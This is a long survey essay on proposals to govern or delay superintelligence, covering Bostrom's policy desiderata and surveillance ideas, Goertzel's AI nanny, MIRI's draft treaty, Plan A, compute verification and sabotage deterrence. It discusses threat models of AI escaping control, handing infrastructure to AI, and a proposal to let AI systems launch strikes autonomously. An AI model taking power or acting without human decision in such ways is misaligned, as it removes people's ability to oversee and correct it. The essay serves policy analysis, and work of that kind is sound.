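*f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*)

In the simplest case, *f* adds the same amount to everyone's starting point. The method is called a "vector field" approach after the mathematical object that assigns an arrow to every point, as a wind map does. A socialist and a libertarian start from different political positions, but both may have reason to move in the same direction.

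One of their examples is a guaranteed income. Giving $40,000 a year to each of 7.6 billion people would cost $304 trillion, nearly four times the world's entire output in 2017. If superintelligence made the economy 75 times larger, which takes a little over six doublings, the same payment would cost 5% of output. Someone who opposes the policy today because of its cost would then have much less reason to oppose it. But the argument would not persuade someone who thinks redistribution is wrong whatever it costs, so the approach does not recommend a change from every starting position.

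The desiderata come in four groups. *Efficiency* concerns the total benefit available and the risk of losing it. It includes "conditional stabilization", the ability to take drastic measures in time if nothing else could prevent a catastrophic failure of cooperation. *Allocation* concerns who gets what. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the risk, so she should also share the benefits. Treating the benefits as compensation for that risk gives the common good principle a firmer basis than generosity does.

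*Population* deals with new beings, including digital minds that might deserve moral consideration. If such minds could vote and also copy themselves, whoever could afford the most copies would win elections. A society would have to deny some persons an equal vote, limit the creation of new ones, or let people buy political power. *Process* deals with how people make decisions. It includes the ability to decide and act worldwide much faster than a treaty allows, or the ability to slow AI down until ordinary politics can keep up.

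*Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the paper for not making clear how much of the important ground its list covers, or why anyone should draw up such a list so early. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete and that concrete proposals need further work. A bigger difficulty is that the desiderata conflict. They include both speedy progress and caution, and both decisive global action and continuity in who holds power. The paper does not rank them, so a government could find support in the list for almost any policy.

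### A machine guardian and an international agency

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the most ambitious institution of the period. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) described an AGI that would surpass humans in intelligence about as much as humans surpass apes, be connected to worldwide surveillance, and control a vast number of robots. The AGI would prevent the development of dangerous technologies and help abolish disease and scarcity. Within 200 years it would hand over to a more intelligent AI, which people would by then have learned to design safely. Goertzel's 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considered a version that would hold back runaway machine intelligence permanently.

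He argued that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that smaller and smaller groups will be able to do more and more damage, and that human institutions cannot monitor them all. He thought a guardian of limited intelligence would be much easier to build than a safe AI that kept improving itself.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed this last point. According to the LessWrong encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, they suggested that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making any superintelligence safe. Goertzel replied to similar critics that a system forbidden to rewrite itself avoids the hardest problem, keeping its goals stable while its intelligence grows. That would make the task easier, but the nanny's initial goals would still have to be right. If someone found a fatal flaw after the nanny had taken charge, Goertzel's only answer was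 "Oops". In that case, people would have deliberately brought about loss of control. Sotala and Yampolskiy were more favorable and thought the idea had promise if anyone could make it work.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. The paper covers AI in general, from biased software to autonomous weapons, and mentions existential threats only in passing. The organisation would begin as an informal forum of governments, companies and academics in a neutral country. It would issue *soft law*, such as non-binding guidelines and standards. *Hard law*, by contrast, is precise and binding, and gives a third party the authority to interpret and enforce it.

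They chose this design by weighing the advantages of hard and soft law. Violations would be hard to spot and tempting to commit, which favours hard law. But states guard their autonomy over anything with military uses, the technology was changing too fast for precise rules, and there was no consensus to write into a treaty. An informal body could start work quickly, before countries adopted conflicting laws that would be embarrassing to reverse.

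The main objection is that governments can ignore soft law, and will when the stakes are highest. Erdélyi and Goldsmith accept that strong oversight and enforcement will probably become essential, and reply that cooperation can become more binding as trust and expertise grow. But they name no event that would start this change, and leave the international community to decide whether it happens. They also concede that an existing body, such as the OECD, might do the job as well as a new one.

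### Surveillance against the worst inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

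Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. The paper defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

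Bostrom considers trying to change people's motives and finds that it would help surprisingly little. He thinks more than one person in a million might be both destructive and impossible to deter, which is about 8,000 people worldwide. Halving that number would cut the risk from this kind of invention by only 5% or 10%. The reason is that nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would need. If the answer is equally likely to lie anywhere across six powers of ten, halving the number of attackers changes the outcome only when the answer falls within one particular factor of two:

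log₁₀(2) / 6 ≈ 0.30 / 6 = 5%

Across three powers of ten the figure is 10%.

That leaves policing and global governance. He argues that a civilisation would need real-time surveillance of everyone to be safe from any black ball of this kind, and that in some cases the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention appears. In one version he sketches, people wear tags with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers look at whatever seems suspicious. Surveillance at home would not stop states from attacking each other, so the world would also need an authority able to enforce cooperation between them.

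The main objection is that such a system could become a catastrophe, because a tyrant who controlled it would be almost impossible to remove. Bostrom does not rebut this, but says that the dangers are well known, that he deliberately left them out, and that any final judgement would have to include them. He also treats whether the hypothesis is true as an open question. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it means the paper is not a case for building the system.

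Other critics doubt the premises. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom's figures already allow for that, since they assume only one person in a million does, or about 8,000 people worldwide. The objection would succeed if the weapon needed a large team, because those people would be scattered and would struggle to find and trust each other.

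### What later proposals kept

Of the early proposals, differential technological development, which means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, has lasted best, partly because people can support it without believing in superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, think superintelligence is an incoherent concept but still want better software security and screening of DNA orders. The common good principle survives mostly as a general promise, as in OpenAI's stated mission to benefit all of humanity.

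Recent treaty drafts revive relinquishment in a temporary form. They would delay superintelligence, largely by controlling the chips that Branwen had singled out. The survey also reported a fear that a country losing the race might launch a nuclear attack on the leader. Later writers on deterrence turned a milder version of that threat, sabotage, into a strategy.

Uploading, the AI nanny and voting rules for digital minds have largely disappeared from policy debate. Later proposals would monitor data centres instead of people, which avoids Bostrom's universal surveillance. That works only while dangerous AI needs a great deal of hardware. If a few people could train such a system on ordinary computers, governments would again have to choose between watching everyone and accepting the risk.

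## Proposals to delay superintelligence by international agreement

Recent proposals for a temporary ban on superintelligence range from a single sentence to a full draft treaty. The most detailed ones rely on an agreement between the United States and China.

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 100,000 people had signed it by the end of 2025, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement sets conditions for ending the ban but does not specify who would enforce it, so it passes only the first of the five tests. A British bill would ban superintelligence under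 national law.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes more specific measures. It calls for 20 years without superintelligence, during which governments would license large training runs, forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their environment, and set up an international body to oversee the rules. Two later designs explain in much more detail how a delay would work.

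### MIRI's four scenarios

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent two decades on the technical problem of making AI safe. In 2023 it began turning to policy, because it thought companies would build superintelligence before anyone solved that problem. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out its research agenda as four ways the world might respond:

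- **Off Switch and Halt.** Governments build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere (the Off Switch), and at some point use it (the Halt).
- **US National Project.** The American government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch.** Companies carry on with little regulation, much as they do now.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage rival projects, an idea taken from the deterrence literature.

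Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four risks. One of these, "bad lock-in", means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
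| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgement, and they depend heavily on the belief that superintelligence built soon would escape control by default. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect people to stay in control, would fill in the third row very differently. The top row describes a halt that works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" separately as a drawback, so the table does not show the risk of trying for a halt and failing.

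A government that rejects the ratings could still help build the switch, the capacity to stop AI development, without agreeing that anyone should stop it now. Barnett and Scher argue that this capacity would also help against terrorism and other threats, and that even people who doubt the case for a halt should want one to be possible.

### The draft agreement

MIRI researchers turned their preferred scenario into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from becoming more dangerous while letting people keep using current systems.

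The draft's main limit is a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Governments would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times as much compute as the ban would allow, so the agreement would end the training of new frontier models.

To enforce the limit, governments would track chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (a high-end Nvidia chip from 2022) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The two numbers fit together. If an H100 does useful work at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its peak, then 16 of them in a year can do

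16 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

The chips in a university laboratory would need about five years to reach the limit, while a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need three days. Monitoring under the agreement can therefore leave out the laboratory but must detect any warehouse-sized cluster.

A limit on computing power is not enough if researchers learn to build more capable AI with less of it, so the draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. For example, a way to train large models on scattered computers would make verification harder.

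Members would first respond to a violation with measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or if there were no time, the draft would let members sabotage the offending project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. Members could take all these steps against countries that never joined as well as against members that cheat.

The draft does better on the five tests than any proposal from the previous decade. It names the risk, sets a numerical trigger and prepares a response. But it would have legal force only if governments signed it, and they have given no indication that they want to.

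### Plan A

The AI Futures Project is a small American non-profit known for *AI 2027*, a forecast that ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, which recommends a way to avoid both. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues wrote it as a year-by-year story because they think most policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

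In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030 if nobody intervened. *What Is AI 2040* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the scenario and its supplements, describes the main stages. In 2029 the United States and China agree to declare their chips and pause all new training. Research restarts in public in 2030. By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and governments hold it at that level while people and AI systems work on *alignment*, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. Cautious development of superintelligence begins in 2040.

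MIRI would stop AI development, whereas Plan A would let it continue up to a ceiling. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, defends this approach, arguing that the length of a delay matters less than what people do with it. Safety research done on weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and strong systems can do much of the research themselves. A deal would also let everyone use safer designs that are less efficient. For example, many current models reason in text that people can read. A model that reasoned in raw numbers might be more efficient but much harder to check. Countries could agree to ban such models and use more chips to make up for the lost efficiency.

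The same author puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out a ten-year Plan A well, 50% if they only cap computing power for ten years, and 20% if they do nothing. Another author, Eli Lifland, puts the chance under Plan A at 42%, according to Hamamoto. The two Plan A estimates differ partly because Lifland averaged over good and bad versions of the plan. These are personal guesses, but they suggest that Plan A depends heavily on regulators making a long series of difficult technical decisions correctly.

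#### Public research

Plan A would make almost all AI training code and algorithms public but keep model weights and users' conversations private. Outside experts could then check how a company trained its model and see whether anyone had given it hidden loyalties. Dozens of companies in many countries would catch up with the leaders. Companies would also gain less from racing because rivals could copy each advance.

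The cost is that secret projects could copy it too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates how much of all AI progress a covert project could use. It assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms and data, and half from the computing power used to train the models:

(0.5 × 67%) + (0.5 × 10%) ≈ 38%

The post labels the 67% as the share of algorithmic progress "defended", but the sum is correct only if 67% is the share that leaks. Under the most secretive alternative, in which auditors work in isolation and can report almost nothing, the total falls to 7%. The public would learn none of the information that matters for safety decisions, compared with 90% under Plan A.

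#### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A makes progress mainly by building more chips because chips, unlike algorithms, do not leak. This creates a danger: if the agreement collapsed, America and China would resume the race with far more computing power than before. Plan A's solution is *mutually assured compute destruction*. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its new ones in Canada. Neither country could defend its centres, so each would destroy its own machines rather than let the other capture them. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves, set in advance to reflect the balance of power before the deal.

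Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the most detailed critique of this idea, describes a second safeguard, in which each country's chips would work only while they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country.

#### What the plan assumes

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, acknowledges its main assumption that America makes only good decisions, because the story requires it. Other countries have to behave realistically. Alexander and his co-authors think China would accept the agreement because it has similar fears and because an enforced tie would suit a country that is losing the race.

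The Plan A team does not expect its proposal to be adopted. According to Hamamoto, five members put the chance of Plan A at between 3% and 15%, and the chance of a race at nearly full speed at between 25% and 50%. In August 2026 the team added that it may be better to start with domestic regulation and extend it abroad later. The day after the plan's release, Larsen, the lead author, published a list of unanswered questions about its feasibility. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) also invited supporters of other strategies to write their own scenarios, since none of them had worked out a strategy in comparable depth.

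### Finding hidden chips

Both designs fail if a country can hide enough computing power. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, says chips are still the best thing to monitor because frontier training needs enormous numbers of them and the buildings that house them are easier to find than data or code. The amount needed has doubled roughly every six months for a decade.

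In Hamamoto's description of Plan A, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents first declare them, and chip factories declare their sales. Analysts then compare the lists, and inspectors visit the sites. About 1% of chips cannot be traced, mostly because of smuggling and scrapped hardware. Satellite images reveal half of those, and both governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest.

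Finding a chip does not reveal what it is doing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, proposes a way to check. Devices on a data centre's network cables record what passes through, and the operator commits to those records before knowing which ones inspectors will choose. Inspectors then repeat a random sample of the calculations on isolated machines. If a fraction *f* of the work breaks the rules and inspectors repeat *n* pieces of it, the chance of catching at least one violation is

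1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If one in every thousand calculations were illicit, checking 3,000 of them would expose the cheating about 95% of the time. Cheating is therefore hard to hide in a monitored building, as long as nobody has tampered with the recording devices.

This equipment is not ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, found that countries could probably verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Physical inspections need no new technology, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. But *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concluded this December that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean switching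 data centres off. Anyone who wants the option of a pause that keeps data centres running has a reason to fund verification research now, whether or not they support either treaty.

Finding hidden chips also gets harder as the world builds more of them. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips is 1% of a world total of ten million, but only 0.01% of a billion. MIRI's proposed halt would avoid some of this problem by removing much of the reason to build more chips.

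Plan A allows for the possibility that inspectors might miss some covert activity. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. The post calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. It still puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the legitimate ones, or coming close enough to force them to act, at around 20%.

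### Better algorithms

A limit in FLOP weakens whenever someone finds a more efficient way to train. Suppose that each year researchers need only a third as much computing power to get the same result. After five years, a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would do what takes 243 times as much today:

3^5 × 10^24 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

That would be a bigger training run than the one that produced GPT-4. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips.

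MIRI proposes restricting the research. This might slow progress a great deal, but it would mean policing ideas. That can go badly, as the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software did, and an algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre. Supporters hope to rely mainly on social pressure. Plan A describes a worldwide shutdown in which AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress slows at least tenfold.

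Plan A lets researchers study and publish new algorithms, and regulates which ones companies may use in large models. This is more compatible with open science, but dangerous methods accumulate in the public literature. Forethought points out that a country breaking the agreement could adopt all the forbidden methods at once.

Neither approach works forever. Alexander acknowledges on Astral Codex Ten that countries could no longer verify each other's compliance if a university's computers became powerful enough to train a dangerous AI. Stopping algorithmic progress completely might require measures that look authoritarian. He concludes that a deal has to achieve its purpose within a few decades.

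### When a nuclear power breaks the agreement

Sanctions or a military strike under MIRI's draft might stop a small country, but bombing the data centres of a nuclear power such as China, Russia or the United States would risk nuclear war. The "low" rating for war in Barnett and Scher's table therefore depends on every nuclear power either joining or backing down. MIRI replies that superintelligence would threaten everyone, including the country that builds it, but this would give a government a reason to comply only if the government believed the claim.

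Plan A tries to remove the need for a strike on home territory by putting the data centres abroad. Forethought doubts that this would work, and the stakes are high because of how much computing power the plan accumulates. By the start of 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much as in 2030, and by 2040 another 100 times. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If one would have taken a year in 2030:

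| Deal collapses in | Growth in computing power | Speed-up | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 10^2 | 5^2 = 25 | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10^4 | 5^4 = 625 | Less than a day |

A response that took several days could come too late. The victim would have to detect the violation and destroy the machines before the other side finished or copied its models elsewhere.

China would also have to be willing to strike if America broke the deal. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects to be struck in return. Here, the same fear would discourage China from punishing a violation. It could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own, along with the factories and robots that by then made up most of the economy. The exchange would also leave China weaker relative to America. Under Plan A, China would have more than half as much computing power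 as America in 2040, but only a tenth as much in the reserves that would survive. A Chinese leader who doubted that AI was about to escape control might well prefer to join the race.

Plan A answers part of this. Each side would destroy its own machines to stop the other from seizing them, so the agreement could collapse without one country bombing another, and the reserves would give both something to return to. This addresses the fear of war well, but it is less convincing on whether countries would have the will to act. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a country that cheats, without waiting for a human decision. That would make the threat more credible, but it would give AI systems the power to start a war under an agreement meant to keep them from taking power.

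Forethought's other suggestion is to freeze the number of chips first and let algorithms improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, countries could still build more chips later, whereas switching in the other direction would mean tearing down thousands of data centres, which nobody would want to do. The drawback is that better algorithms would leak to secret projects, which is why Plan A favours chips. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall and supports Plan A's basic logic.

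Agreements can also weaken without anyone cheating. One of Plan A's supplements gives an international slowdown about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. If the risk stayed constant, a deal would have a 25% chance of lasting the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* proposes, and a 12.5% chance of lasting 30. Barnett and Scher say it might take decades of research before a halt could safely end.

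This is the AI Futures Project's main reason for preferring its own plan, Plan A, to a complete shutdown, though it is sympathetic to a shutdown and thinks one might even be better. If Plan A failed, the world would have learned more about safety than after a failed shutdown, but it would be racing much faster. The choice between them depends on how long an agreement can last and how much safety research needs advanced AI, and there is little evidence on either.

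### The cost of waiting

Barnett and Scher list the delay of AI's benefits as a disadvantage of a halt. Their draft would limit the loss by keeping existing AI available, but people would still go without any advances that better systems might have produced, including the life-saving ones that accelerationists stress.

Plan A's supporters reply that the world would still change quickly under their plan. In their scenario, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032. An interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes growth that later approaches a doubling every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Alexander argues that this pace is faster than anything the accelerationists predict.

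The argument is weaker than it seems because it compares Plan A with a race that ends in disaster and assumes AI will be able to transform the economy within a few years. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, suspected that growth of 50% in a year was "science fantasy". If he is right, governments would have put much of the chip industry under international supervision for modest gains. Alexander concedes that if AI brings only a few useful innovations by the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything".

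### Who would hold the power

The objection that regulation concentrates power is stronger against a body that can stop AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of bad lock-in as "mid" even in their own preferred scenario.

Some people fear that regulating AI chips would lead to a surveillance state. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that Plan A mainly regulates specialised chips costing around $40,000 each, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop. Linking hundreds of cheap chips together does not work well enough to replace the specialised ones. This reply is convincing as long as dangerous AI needs specialised chips.

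The main defence of Plan A is that it spreads power. Because research is public, countries can keep their own regulators, who can see and match each other's rules, and no company gets far ahead. The AI policy commentator Séb Krier objected that governments would still gain a lot of control in the name of transparency. The authors replied that they do not want to nationalise AI companies, that the American government already has strong powers over them, and that openness would make those powers easier to see.

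Levelling the field also changes who might win if the deal fails. Forethought worries that China would by then have caught up in algorithms and chip technology and could use its industrial strength to dominate. It regards a single global dictator as the worst possible outcome, but thinks Plan A reduces the danger from AI by much more than it increases the danger of such a dictatorship.

The largest transfer of power comes at the end of the scenario, in 2040, when people hand over so many institutions and so much equipment to AI systems that, by the scenario's own account, they could no longer shut them all down. The authors expect those systems to be trustworthy by then, with publicly known values and many different developers. Alexander adds that elected leaders would still make policy while AI controlled things like nuclear weapons. As with Goertzel's AI nanny, people who discovered a flaw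 after the handover might have no way to correct it.

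## Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence by threat of sabotage

MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A both need the American and Chinese governments to agree. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the two countries could restrain each other even without an agreement, because each can sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

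*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a strategy with three parts. *Deterrence* is meant to stop any state from using superintelligence to dominate the others. *Nonproliferation* is meant to keep terrorists from obtaining AI that could help them make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. To that end, governments would track advanced chips and companies would guard their models against theft. *Competitiveness* means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. For the United States, it includes making more chips at home, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan.

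The dispute over *Superintelligence Strategy* is about deterrence. Nonproliferation and competitiveness caused little controversy, and even Wildeford and Delaney supported both in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

### How the standoff would work

Hendrycks and his co-authors call their form of deterrence *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

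The argument starts from an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains why this would frighten other states. A country that began a recursion might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, then develop weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. It could promise to use its AI peacefully, but nobody could hold it to that promise afterwards. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too. They would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it finished, and a government that expected sabotage would have less reason to start.

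The paper arranges the possible forms of sabotage as an escalation ladder. A state might begin by covertly interfering with a training run, which would give the other side a chance to back down. It might then move on to open cyberattacks, and then to strikes on data centres or their power supply. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, because frontier AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* claims more cautiously that MAIM will become the default as nations recognise the possibility. That claim is easier to defend. Data centres are already vulnerable, but this deters a government only if it expects a rival to sabotage them.

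To make the standoff more stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states tell each other what would provoke sabotage, agree on ways to inspect data centres, and build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. It also says states should avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

### Seeing what a rival is building

A government cannot deter a project it does not know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's work. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a real threat that came from better algorithms instead of more hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek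 released R1, a model built for much less than its American competitors spent, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

Analysts who try harder to avoid missing threats will raise more false alarms. Suppose each country has a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other has begun a recursion. The chance of at least one such mistake in ten years, across both countries, is

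1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that their proposal would improve visibility because a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis calls this circular, since the threat is credible only if the state can already tell when to carry it out. Ordinary spying could provide that information at first, because security at most AI companies is lax.

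That conflicts with nonproliferation, which requires better security. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies, so that other countries can still see what the companies are doing. In principle, a company could keep out terrorists without keeping out Chinese intelligence, but it is hard to imagine an American government telling companies to leave that gap open.

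### Knowing when someone has crossed the line

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country advances towards superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI thinks this is about as late as the line could be drawn, because recursive self-improvement might move too fast for any response. AI's help to researchers also grows gradually, with no obvious point at which it becomes full automation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say the early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

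Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested that threshold. They accept that a line at "AGI" would be too vague.

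The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks. A foreign government gains little by shutting down the American power grid in peacetime, but an AI company benefits commercially from each additional piece of research it automates, so it will keep approaching a vaguely defined limit.

MIRI would put the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Those are easier to monitor, but the world would lose some of the benefits of advanced AI. The regime would then resemble MIRI's treaty, with sabotage to enforce it.

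### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Mazarr says in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In war games that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both carried on at a slower pace.

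A delay can still matter. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. If sabotage cost American developers nine months and China lost nothing, China would take the lead. But America would probably retaliate, and if both sides lost nine months, their relative positions would not change. The world would gain some time for safety research, but neither country would have a new reason to stop.

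Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic problem. A state that abandons its project to avoid sabotage loses the project, which is also roughly what it would lose if sabotage succeeded. It might as well try. Let *q* be the chance that the project survives, *G* the value of winning, *c* the cost of the project, and *P* any further punishment if it fails. Racing is worthwhile if

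*qG* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*P*

With invented values of 1,000 for *G* and 10 for *c*, and no further punishment, a state should race whenever its chance of success is above 1%, so sabotage would have to work 99% of the time to deter it. If failure also brought a punishment of 500, the state would need a chance above 34%, and sabotage that worked two thirds of the time would be just enough. MIRI also argues, without using the formula, that sabotage alone is probably too weak, so the threat would have to include wider attacks, which are more likely to start a war.

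The formula makes racing look better than it is. It treats winning as a pure gain, although the winner might lose control of what it built. Cautious leaders might also refuse to gamble even when the formula shows a net benefit.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be more effective than the critics expect. The data centres used for frontier training are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Protecting the data centres and the hardware supply would take money and effort away from research. They add that MAIM could be useful even against a government determined to race, because it would slow the project down. It would also reveal how far that government was willing to go if it kept going after early attacks.

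### Keeping the conflict small

The United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that the United States might deter China from carrying out its threat of sabotage. Chinese leaders could decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that better cybersecurity could make the situation worse. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage covertly, missile strikes would be the only credible threat left, with no milder options to try first.

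Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Peace in the Cold War depended on each superpower keeping weapons that would survive a first strike, so neither gained by attacking first. Under MAIM a state must attack first, before its rival's project succeeds.

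Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ. They describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A state that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it could not identify the attacker, so MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They also argue that superintelligence would create a danger of war even without MAIM, and that agreed warnings and limited first steps would reduce that danger.

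The Iranian comparison does not settle whether sabotage would lead to escalation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or America going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, especially while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that America risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might take a similar risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way.

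Delaney tried to put numbers on the whole argument in December 2025. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone built superintelligence. If so, he thought China was 60% likely to respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and America 60% likely to back down rather than risk a world war:

0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 25%

These are personal guesses, and modest changes to them have a large effect on the result. Three estimates of 80% would give a combined probability of 51%. A standoff could also begin and then fail if one country secretly broke out of it.

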